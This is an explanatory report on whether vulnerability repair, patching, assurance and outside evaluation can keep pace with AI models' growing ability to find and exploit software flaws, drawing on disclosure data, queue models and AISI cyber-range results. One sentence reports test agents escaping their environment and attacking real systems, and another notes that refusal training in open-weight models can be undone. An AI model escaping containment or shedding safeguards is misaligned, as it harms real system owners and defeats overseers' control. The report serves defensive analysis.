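# Whether cyber defence, assurance and expert scrutiny can keep pace with the cyber capability of AI models

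## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Cyber security is the practice of stopping people from doing things on computer systems that the owners do not allow. Much of it involves finding mistakes in software, which attackers want to exploit and defenders want to fix. Until recently both sides relied on a fairly small number of skilled people, but AI models now do a good part of this work. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and at universities in France and the US, surveyed the evidence in *SoK*. They concluded that by October 2025 AI agents (models that plan and carry out a task over many steps) could find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help.

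Whether defence can keep pace depends on assurance and outside scrutiny as well as repair. Assurance is evidence and argument, which others can check, that a model or a defence meets a stated level of safety or security. Outside scrutiny means that people who do not work for the developers examine the models, often without being free to use them.

### The life of one flaw

Suppose two volunteers maintain a free library (ready-made code that other programs include) for opening scanned documents. A large software company builds the library into its document viewer, and a small hospital runs the viewer on its reception desk computers. In 2013 one of the volunteers writes a routine that reads an image's size from the file, but forgets to check that the number makes sense.

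That is a vulnerability, or flaw, which means a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of flaws, an insecure factory setting should count as a vulnerability, but a bug with no effect on security should not. Nobody notices the flaw in this example for thirteen years. Flaws that old are fairly common. Lbath and colleagues found that, where the age of the code is known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October 2026 as in 2025.

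In early 2026 somebody finds it. If the finder is a criminal, the next step is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of the flaw, and the volunteers hear nothing. The flaw is then a zero-day: attackers are using it before its maker has published a fix. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly count, use the word in this sense and found 90 zero-days in 2025, with the obvious limit that they could only count the ones somebody detected. (Many writers also call a flaw a zero-day when its maker merely does not know about it, whether or not anyone has attacked. The narrower sense is the useful one here.)

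Suppose the finder is honest and on 2 March reports the flaw privately to the volunteers, promising to publish nothing until there is a fix or a fixed period, commonly 90 days, has run out. This is called coordinated disclosure. The flaw is kept secret because announcing a problem with no remedy can give attackers the advantage, according to *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports. The arrangement only works if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, which was a safer assumption in the past than it is now. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. But in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

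The flaw also needs a public label, which for a disclosed vulnerability is commonly a CVE identifier. The organisations that can assign one are often software makers. Two volunteers probably don't have that status, so they ask MITRE, the non-profit that acts as assigner of last resort. If they refuse or don't reply, the finder can ask MITRE instead. The company's viewer doesn't get its own identifier, because products that share the vulnerable code share one. The CVE Program tells assigners to issue an identifier whether or not a fix exists. Lbath and colleagues report that the number of CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Those figures count only disclosed flaws, so the total number of flaws may have risen or fallen.

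On 11 May the volunteers publish a fix, which has to remove the cause of the flaw without breaking the library. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw fully. The company then puts the repaired library into its viewer, tests the result and ships it on 1 June. The hospital installs the update on 20 July.

The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given system. For the reception desk it is ten weeks, and the flaw is public throughout. Security people call a flaw at this stage an N-day. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, points out that N-days can be the more dangerous kind, since the published fix shows an attacker where the mistake was. Working back from the fix to an exploit used to take experts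 weeks, which gave everyone else time to update, but the study found that a model can do it in hours. Most cyberattacks target known flaws that organisations have not patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

A seven-week delay often isn't negligence on the hospital's part, because IT teams have to test updates to avoid crashing their systems, as Axios notes, and many updates require downtime. Even fast updating leaves a delay between writing a fix and installing it. In the Xiao and colleagues study, fixes for the Firefox browser sat in public source code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Microsoft's automatic service for Windows took about seven days to offer an update to 90% of the machines in a fleet, and forced a restart only on day 11.

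Two groups have to deal with the invented flaw, and the distinction between them is central to the subject. Software makers (here the volunteers and the company) can change the code. Operators (here the hospital) run the software and can only install what the makers send or limit the damage some other way. A statistic about "fixing" may describe either group, and one group's results can improve while the other's worsen. Some organisations are both makers and operators. A cloud provider that writes and runs its own service, for example, can close the patch gap by itself.

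### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI systems automated parts of cyberattacks but that nobody had reported one carrying out a real attack from end to end. Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network alone, though the network had no active defenders. By July, agents under evaluation at OpenAI had escaped their test environment and attacked real systems.

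Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which is called restricted release. Developers who keep a model on their own computers can also add safeguards, which are refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks meant to stop misuse. These measures work poorly for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot monitor a copy on someone else's machine or ban its user, and, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, people with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse. AISI put the best open-weight models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber ability, so people without access to a restricted model will probably have the same capabilities within a year.

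### Three comparisons of rates

"Keeping pace" is vague until someone says which speeds are being compared. At least three comparisons matter, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them.

*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) compares flaws fixed with flaws found using a ratio called remediation coverage, which is the number of confirmed flaws a product's maker has removed divided by the number it has confirmed. The confirmed flaws that remain unrepaired are the backlog. If a team confirms 100 flaws a month and fixes 80, coverage is 80% and the backlog grows by 20 a month. If an AI model then doubles the number confirmed to 200 a month while the team still fixes 80, coverage halves to 40%, but the backlog grows by 120 a month, six times as fast as before.

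"Time to fix" can be misleading for the same reason, because it usually covers only the flaws that someone did fix. Sistany gives an example from the operators' side. The security firm Qualys found that organisations closed known exploited flaws in a median of nine days, no slower than before, while the workload of such flaws grew by 78%. But over roughly the same period, the share of these flaws that organisations had fully dealt with fell from 38% to 26%, according to the telecoms company Verizon.

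A team can improve its coverage ratio by looking less hard for flaws, as Sistany concedes. Coverage also doesn't measure whether attackers want to exploit the unrepaired flaws.

Another comparison is between the attacks launched and the attacks detected and contained. When an attacker gets in through an unpatched flaw, the outcome depends on whether defenders notice and cut off the affected machines in time. Attackers also get in by other routes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon figures in which attackers exploited a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, abused login details in 22% and used phishing (tricking people with false messages) in 16%; the security firm Mandiant, which sees a different set of victims, puts exploitation at 33%. Perfect patching would still leave most of these breaches possible, because they didn't involve exploiting a vulnerability.

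Experts are fairly pessimistic about the near term. In the National Academies' rapid consultation, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), US specialists judged that an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw and writing an exploit, is easy to speed up, whereas checking alerts and coordinating a response across teams is not. They thought defenders might come out ahead over a longer period, because they can see the whole of their own systems and can have AI watch them continuously. These are informed judgements. No one has measured the effects, and doing so would be hard because unnoticed attacks can't be counted. Charrier and colleagues suspect that their own count is too low for routers and similar devices at the edge of a network, most of which cannot run the usual detection software.

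The remaining pair is new model capability and the time needed to examine it. Examination takes time because someone has to build a test, run it, and work out whether a failure reflects the model or the test. Models keep improving in the meantime. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that after AISI's April result a later version of Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's simulated networks, which leaves little room to measure further gains on them. AISI had already warned that tests without defences would stop distinguishing between the strongest models. Test results can also be too high or too low. Bengio and colleagues note that a model can score too well because it saw the test during training, and that outsiders have reportedly drawn more ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

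If open-weight models follow within four to seven months, an examination that takes a year will finish after everyone has access to the ability it describes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the research group's measurements, gives a similar lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Slow examination also hurts defenders more directly. Bengio and colleagues observe that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools makes it hard to adopt them where reliability is essential. A hospital, for example, mostly can't use a tool that works only half the time, though an attacker can.

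### Why the answer depends on who is asking

In the example of the library flaw, the large company is in the best position. It owns most of its code, can afford the strongest models, and employs the people who can repair what a model finds. Lbath and colleagues report that three large software makers shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate after scanning their own code. For such a firm, cheap discovery of flaws may be almost entirely beneficial, provided that its engineers can test and release the fixes they write.

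The two volunteers also receive findings, but they have no engineers to deal with them. Strangers with AI tools send them reports, some valid and some not, and each one takes an evening to check. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues examined, outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. AI can't be blamed for all of this, because a bulk programme that ran before AI models did the finding had the same low share, and the programmes differ in the quality and severity of their reports. Still, if findings outpace repairs anywhere, it is likely to be in volunteer projects like this one. The large company's viewer then has the unfixed flaws too, because it contains the volunteers' code.

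The hospital only installs fixes that others write for flaws that others find, so comparing the number of flaws found with the number fixed barely describes its position. When software makers fix more flaws, the hospital has more updates to test and install, and each published fix also gives attackers a hint about where to look. A year in which the software industry repairs twice as many flaws could therefore be more dangerous for a hospital that can install only as many updates as before. Some of its equipment is even harder to update. Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the manufacturer can change. The realistic protection for these devices is to separate them from the rest of the network, which government guidance recommends, although Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how well it works.

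### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all three comparisons for all three organisations. Eight kinds bear on them.

- Theoretical models work out what follows if discovery outruns repair, as *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) does for a simulated company network, and so reveal which quantities matter most.
- Controlled tests, of attack and of defence, show what a model can do when researchers fix the target, the tools and the budget.
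- A natural experiment can separate the effect of a stronger model from everything else that changed in the same year; *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave some firms early access to Mythos Preview.
- From attack records one can learn what attackers actually did, including the exploited share, which is the fraction of disclosed flaws with evidence of use in attacks.
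- Disclosure records trace flaws from report to fix, and show where they get stuck.
- Comparisons of open-weight and closed models give an estimate of how long restricted release keeps an ability out of general reach.
- Assurance documents reveal what developers will commit to in writing about their safeguards, and how much of it anyone else could check.
- Outside investigations can bring out failures that a developer missed or did not mention, within the limits of whatever access the investigators got.

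## Models of the race between attackers and defenders

Most hopes that AI will favour defenders rest on the idea that finding and fixing flaws makes software safer. The security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned this in 2004, and the question is still not quite settled. The dispute is relevant because recent models of AI and cyber security depend on the same two unknowns: how many flaws a program has left, and how likely an attacker is to find a flaw that a defender has just found.

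### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compares two histories of the same flaw. In the first, an honest researcher finds it, and the maker announces the flaw and publishes the fix together. Attackers read the announcement and break into machines whose owners have not updated yet. In the second, a criminal finds the flaw first and uses it secretly until somebody notices. The damage from this secret use is additional, because the announcement and the break-ins that follow it still happen.

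The criminal's history is clearly worse, but an honest finder isn't choosing between the two. If she keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else ever finds the flaw, and then it does no damage at all. So disclosure lowers the expected damage only if

p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost,

where p is the probability that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. With invented numbers, if quiet use by criminals does as much damage as the rush after an announcement, p has to exceed 50%. If it does a quarter as much, p has to exceed 80%.

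Rescorla had no direct measurement of p, so he inferred it from how fast flaws run out. If a program has a limited stock of flaws, discoveries should slow down over the years, and any given flaw will probably be found eventually. If discoveries don't slow down, the stock must be so large that two people will rarely find the same flaw. Using a public database of flaws, he found no clear decline in any of the four operating systems he examined (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). Even when he pooled the data in a way he knew would exaggerate any decline, it took about two and a half years for half of the flaws to be found.

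He concluded that the evidence didn't show the effort to be worthwhile, but he didn't show that it was wasted. Two of his four systems had only 39 and 51 flaws, and with samples that small he could easily have missed a real decline. He also limited the argument to the routine discovery of familiar kinds of flaw, and accepted that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, thought the database was the problem, because it often left out older versions that had the same flaw and so made flaws look younger than they were. In 2006 they used the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, to trace 140 flaws to the releases that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the version of May 1998. Reports of those older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven and a half years they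 studied to 28 in the second half. A statistical model they fitted to the report dates suggested that people had found about two thirds of the flaws in the 1998 version by the end of that period.

So flaws can run out, at least in a project that works hard to remove them, but this happens slowly. The median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were searching, and reports would also have fallen if researchers had lost interest in old OpenBSD code. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both had become more secure. But these two projects may not be typical. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* covers many projects and reports no general rise or fall in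 security bugs, although they can rise or fall sharply in a single project.

Defenders can rely on depletion less than the OpenBSD result suggests, for two reasons. First, new code can bring new flaws. At least 61% of the lines in OpenBSD at the end of the study had not changed since 1998, and commercial products are probably less stable. Shi and colleagues also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Second, the number of flaws left to find depends on the search method. An estimate that two thirds of the flaws are gone covers only those that the methods of 2005 could find. A better tool can find more in a program that looked nearly clean, and the jump in reports of decade-old severe flaws in 2026 is what one would expect if AI models had done this.

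### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2017 two groups tried to measure rediscovery directly. For the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private group's records of more than 200 exploits, from 2002 to 2016, for flaws that had no public fix when the group found them. They checked how many of the flaws other people had since found and disclosed. The overlap was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.7% over a year (the figure Lbath and colleagues cite) and 40% over the full 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

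Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports to software makers instead. Of about 2,700 flaws, most of them serious, in Chrome, Android, Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL, 12.7% had at least two independent finders. The rate ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report. The OpenSSL figure is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws and does not include the best-known case, Heartbleed, which two teams found within days of each other after it had been in the code for years.

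The two studies disagree partly because they studied different people. Researchers who report flaws for a reward may well examine the same popular products at the same time, whereas a group that builds exploits for private use may be looking for something else. Neither figure is the p in Rescorla's inequality, because *Taking Stock* counts rediscoveries by honest researchers, which do no harm, and neither study includes attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret.

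Putting the figures into the inequality still gives a rough check. At 5.7%, quiet use by criminals would have to do more than 16 times the damage of the public rush for disclosure to be worthwhile. The multiple falls to about seven at 12.7%, and to one and a half at RAND's 14-year figure of 40%. Rescorla's doubts therefore look fairly strong over a short horizon but much weaker over the life of a long-lived product.

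If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they should find the same vulnerabilities more often. Rescorla assumed that different researchers probe different parts of a program, so their finds are mostly independent. When a critic on a mailing list replied that his experience was very much the opposite, Rescorla (2004) conceded that the question was open and needed more study. Ablon and Bogart explained their low figure in a similar way, saying that the private group and the public researchers may have had different targets and used different techniques.

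Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 100. If they search independently, the defender will on average find 10 of the attacker's 100. If they run the same model with the same tools, both will tend to start by finding the flaws that are easiest for that model, and the overlap could be anywhere between 10 and 100. How close it gets to 100 is uncertain, because models give different answers on different runs and people point them at different code with different budgets. The PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks of one another fits this prediction, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such overlap occurs.

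More overlap makes finding flaws more worthwhile for defenders, because each fix is more likely to remove one that an attacker has or soon will have (in Rescorla's terms, p rises). But it also makes unfixed flaws harder to keep secret. At the old 90-day rate, someone holding 500 reported but unfixed flaws could expect outsiders to find about four of them before the deadline. At ten times that rate, outsiders would find more than 40, and coordinated disclosure would work well only for makers who can fix flaws quickly.

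### What happens when both sides invest more

Suppose AI reduces the effort of searching for software flaws equally for attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that the two effects generally don't cancel out. According to the summary of their result in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot. This is because an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed, and a system that stays the same has a finite number of flaws.

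In a toy calculation made for this report, a system has 100 flaws, and each side has the same probability of finding any given flaw, independently of the other. The outcome depends on how many flaws the attacker finds and the defender misses.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker has (average) | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
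| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides improve from 10% to 50%, the attacker's advantage nearly triples, then shrinks until it almost disappears. In the last column, where a single flaw is enough to get in, a defender who finds 99% of the flaws is still more likely than not to lose.

Defence therefore wins only if the defender finds and fixes practically every flaw in a system that stays the same. Murphy and Stone point out that real systems are far from static, since makers add features, fixes sometimes introduce new flaws, and new staff bring new openings. They also cite a forecast that AI will leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones. Other differences from the simplified model favour defence. Some attacks need several flaws in a row, so removing one flaw stops the attack. And if both sides use similar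 AI models, the defender will tend to find the same flaws as the attacker, which leaves fewer that only the attacker knows about.

None of this shows whether attackers or defenders are ahead today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) sensibly argues against trying to settle that question, because "balance" can mean efficiency, the extent of the damage or several other things, and the aim is to shift it towards defence in any case. The scaling argument is more useful as a warning that, even if defenders win in the end, security can get worse for some time first. How long that lasts depends on how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities they find.

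### Repair as a queue

Faghani's *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* models repair as a queue, whereas the toy calculation treats a flaw as fixed once a defender finds it. Flaws join the queue as people discover them, a team can repair only so many per week, and the rest wait.

Each system has a hidden stock of flaws. Discovery and incidental clean-ups shrink the stock, and new code adds to it. People discover flaws faster when the stock is larger, and AI multiplies that rate by some factor. Only a fraction of the discoveries are real and worth acting on, and those join the repair queue. The queue stays under control if, averaged over a long period, fewer flaws join it per week than the team can repair (the stability condition).

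A team that can normally fix flaws faster than they arrive can still face a backlog for years after a temporary surge. Suppose 40 flaws arrive each week and the team can fix 50, so no backlog builds up. A new AI model then starts finding an extra 80 a week from a stock of 3,000 old flaws. Arrivals rise to 120 a week and the backlog grows by 70 a week, reaching 2,625 when the old stock runs out after 37.5 weeks. Arrivals then fall back to 40 a week, but the team reduces the backlog by only 10 a week, so it needs about five more years to clear it.

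| Flaws the team can fix per week | Backlog at its peak | Time from peak to clear | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,625 | 262.5 weeks (about 5 years) | 300 weeks |
| 60 | 2,250 | 112.5 weeks (about 2 years) | 150 weeks |
| 100 | 750 | 12.5 weeks | 50 weeks |

Doubling the team's capacity cuts the clearing time from five years to about 12 weeks. The total time is 3,000 divided by the spare capacity left after the ordinary 40 a week. Even raising capacity from 50 to 60 a week doubles the spare capacity from 10 to 20 and so halves the total time, although it barely lowers the peak.

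(The constant 80 a week is a simplification. In Faghani's model discovery slows as the stock drains. If the surge starts at 80 a week and tapers off in that way, the slowest team's backlog peaks at about 1,850 after a year and a half, but still takes about 300 weeks in total to clear, because the amount of work is the same.)

Small changes in workload or capacity most affect the repair times of teams already close to their limit. In the simplest textbook queue, the average time an item spends waiting and under repair is one divided by the spare capacity. A team that can fix 50 flaws a week takes a tenth of a week per flaw when 40 arrive and a full week when 49 arrive. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) models repairs at the open-source organisation Apache, with a similar result. Near saturation, small changes in the capacity reserved for critical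 flaws make large differences to how long those flaws wait.

Faghani writes that if AI multiplies discovery, a team needs either a matching increase in repair capacity or fewer arrivals. His equations show this is true only during a surge. In the long run, nobody can discover flaws faster than programmers create them, so arrivals settle at the rate at which new code introduces flaws, however good the search tool is. A better tool therefore causes a temporary surge, and overload becomes permanent only if programmers introduce more flaws or the team repairs fewer. Repeated surges could still feel like permanent overload. If a stronger model exposed another 3,000 old flaws every year, the team that fixes 100 a week would finish each batch about two weeks before the next one arrived, and the team that fixes 50 would fall further behind every year.

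When more findings come in than people can assess, serious flaws get stuck behind trivial ones, which adds to the harm from waiting. Faghani models this as a loss of sorting quality that grows with the overload. Attackers are also getting faster. If a repair takes 60 days and an exploit takes 40, the system is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the exploit time to 5 days and the repair still takes 60, exposure rises to 55 days.

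The last part of the model covers how an intrusion spreads. Faghani represents a company as a network whose connections vary in strength; a shared administrator password, for example, is a strong connection. An intruder in one system can reach its neighbours, more easily if they have unrepaired flaws. As with an infectious disease, there is a threshold. An intrusion dies out if defenders clean up compromised systems faster than it spreads, and otherwise it grows. Backlogs make the threshold easier to cross, while segmentation, which means cutting or weakening connections, makes it harder.

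Faghani compared the remedies in a simulation of 260 connected systems. He argues that segmentation can do more than faster repair in networks with a few highly connected hubs, but in his results for such a network, with discovery at eight times the normal speed, repair did more. The compromised share of the network, weighted by importance, was 0.657 when he doubled repair capacity, 0.828 when he instead segmented the network by weakening its connections by 60%, and 0.623 when he did both. Segmentation may have added little because direct attacks compromised so many of the simulated systems, regardless of the connections between them.

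Faghani acknowledges that the numbers are synthetic, but two of his modelling choices matter more. One is that the simulated systems never recover, because the probability that an intruder controls a system can rise but not fall. This leaves out most of what a security team does after a break-in.

The model also assumes that hidden flaws are harmless. It counts risk only from flaws that have been discovered but not repaired, so faster discovery almost has to look dangerous. This is Rescorla's argument with p set to zero. In the worked example, suppose that the old flaws surfaced at only 10 extra a week. The team would never have a backlog, but clearing all 3,000 flaws would take 300 weeks, and until then the remaining ones would sit in the software unseen. Slow discovery is safer if attackers rarely find the same flaws. But if attackers run models much like the defenders', a known backlog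 is probably better than a hidden stock of the same size, because the team can repair the worst flaws first.

### Organisations that patch late

The scaling argument and the queue model both assume that defenders act on the flaws they know of. Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations barely do. These "trailing-edge" organisations, as they call them, have old software, few security staff and slow updates. In the toy calculation, if the defender's chance of finding and fixing a flaw stays at 10% while the attacker's chance of finding it rises from 10% to 90%, the number of flaws that only the attacker has rises from 9 to 81, and there is no point at which defence starts to win.

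Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). They argue that businesses have survived this neglect because skilled attackers were scarce and went after better targets. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in skilled labour and brings in $4,000 on average. An attacker seeking profit wouldn't launch it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same firm becomes worth attacking, even though its defences haven't changed. They add that AI may hide the habits and reused tools that investigators use to identify attackers, so fear of arrest would deter fewer people.

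Late patching did enormous damage even before AI models could write exploits. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. The attackers collected only about $250,000, so victims can suffer heavy losses even when attackers gain little from them. Staff at the credit agency Equifax began installing an urgent fix in March 2017 and finished within days, but they missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. The company took 76 days to notice the breach.

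In August 2025, Murphy and Stone forecast a surge in attacks on such firms. Their reasoning about incentives is persuasive, but it isn't enough to predict the size of the surge, because cheaper attacks still have to get past whatever protection others give the victims.

A small firm doesn't need a good security team if another company's team protects its systems. Its phones and browsers can update themselves, and it can rent email, storage and accounting from a large provider that patches its own machines promptly. Rescorla recommended automatic patching for a related reason. If most machines update immediately, disclosing a flaw does less harm to the public, and finding flaws becomes worthwhile even when rediscovery is rare. On this view, firms that are slow to patch share in the leading firms' gains if they let those firms manage enough of their systems.

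Murphy and Stone accept that some of the benefit reaches customers in this way, such as people who use Apple's devices or host services with Google, but they point out that customers also run a lot of their own software, which no outside provider updates. The argument that providers' defences protect their customers is therefore strong for the computers at a hospital's reception desk, but weak for its scanners or a records system that a contractor wrote fifteen years ago. Relying on a few providers also creates hubs like those in Faghani's network, where one break-in can reach many customers.

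Organisations also have to accept the help. Years before the attack, auditors had told Equifax to install automated patching tools and keep an accurate inventory of its systems, which would probably have caught the forgotten application. The company had not followed the advice, even though it had a security executive, a staffed IT department and regular audits.

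## Controlled tests of how well AI models attack

Models of the race between attackers and defenders take the attacker's ability as an input, such as the chance of finding a flaw or the number of days needed to write an exploit. Controlled tests try to measure that ability. Researchers give an AI model a target, some tools and a budget, and record how far it gets. The targets range from a single flaw to a whole simulated company. Scores rose steeply on all of them during 2026, and the harder job now is working out what those scores mean for a real network.

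### Time horizons

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of a set of expert-level security puzzles, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Such a score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the puzzles were. AISI therefore also measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

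AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute arrives at the figure. The institute tests models on self-contained exercises in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a system. It timed human experts on over a third of the exercises and relies on experts' estimates of how long the rest take. The researchers then use each model's success rates to estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes.

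The estimate requires a curve that relates success to task length. A common choice, which the research non-profit METR uses for software tasks, is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 80%, this gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/b). If h is four hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour. If b is 0.5, it is only 15 minutes, although the 50% horizon is still four hours.

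A time horizon therefore means little without its success rate, and 80% may be too strict for judging attackers, who don't need a reliable tool if they can easily retry. A model that succeeds half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). This keeps older and newer models comparable, but AISI accepts that the results understate what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its tests on simulated networks, and thinks recent models would do even better with more.

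In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours would take a little over three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster one.

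Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. About half a year after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the limit.

The method mostly fails when scores are this high. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the curve never drops to 80% within the range of the tasks, and the data can't show where it would. The longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, so the upper bounds for both models are very uncertain. AISI found that without the token limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon.

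For the trend before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks give a similar 4.2 months. This is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on any one model. Leaving out models wouldn't reveal a problem with the tasks, though, because every model faces the same six long ones, and the institute has few human timings for those. If those tasks happen to suit AI models, all the recent estimates of their ability are too high. Still, the error would have to be very large for the true doubling time to be years rather than months.

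### Writing exploits

The exercises used to measure time horizons are mostly artificial. Exploit-writing benchmarks, such as Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026), use flaws from real software. According to Epoch AI, *ExploitBench* has 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chromium browser that runs the code in web pages. All were reported in 2024 or later and already have fixes. The model attacks an ordinary release of V8 with its default protections on.

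A model gets some credit for making the program reach the faulty code, more for causing a crash, more again for gaining partial control, and the most for running code of its choosing. A pass-or-fail score would hide most of these differences. Many flaws can crash a program, which is a nuisance, but an attacker who can run any code may be able to take over whatever the program has access to. Getting from a crash to that level of control used to require rare skill.

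In the May 2026 results, Mythos Preview got as far as running its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on two. Each success typically cost about $220 for Mythos Preview, while the cheapest overall, by GPT-5.5, cost $14. *ExploitBench* also recorded a run in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, broke out of V8's sandbox, an extra barrier meant to contain attackers who can already run their own code.

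V8 is a hard target because Google has spent years protecting it. Bugcrowd, a security company, argued after the May results that publicly available models couldn't yet replace the best human exploit writers, but could probably already fully exploit less protected software. That seems a reasonable inference, since the software on a hospital's older equipment, for example, is unlikely to have V8's defences, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

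ExploitBench uses known flaws, so it does not test whether a model can find a flaw by itself. It comes closest to measuring the threat during the patch gap, but it only tests an attack on a single program, while an attacker who wants a company's research files has to get through many.

### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated network in which researchers can watch a whole attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step range that represents a small company, and human professionals need about 20 hours to work through it. The attacker starts with some access to the network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. In April 2026 it finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, Blockport reports. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

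A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 finished 3. On "Cooling Tower", a range no model had completed before, the later Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that the gain came from a newer version of the same model, so counting new releases can miss changes in ability.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 50% would finish three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time and six or more about 38% of the time, so the increase from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since earlier models had never finished it.

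Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a model must complete all 32 steps and gets only one try at each. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes about 3% of its attempts. At 96% per step it finishes 27%, and at 98% more than half. Real models can go back and try something else, so these figures don't describe any actual model. But they show how a fairly modest improvement can take a model from almost never finishing a range to usually finishing it, and why a low score on a range is weak evidence that success is far off.

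### Zero Energy

The Last Ones had weak defences and a deliberate way in, and by late 2026 the institute wanted a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the one it built in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on cyber security.

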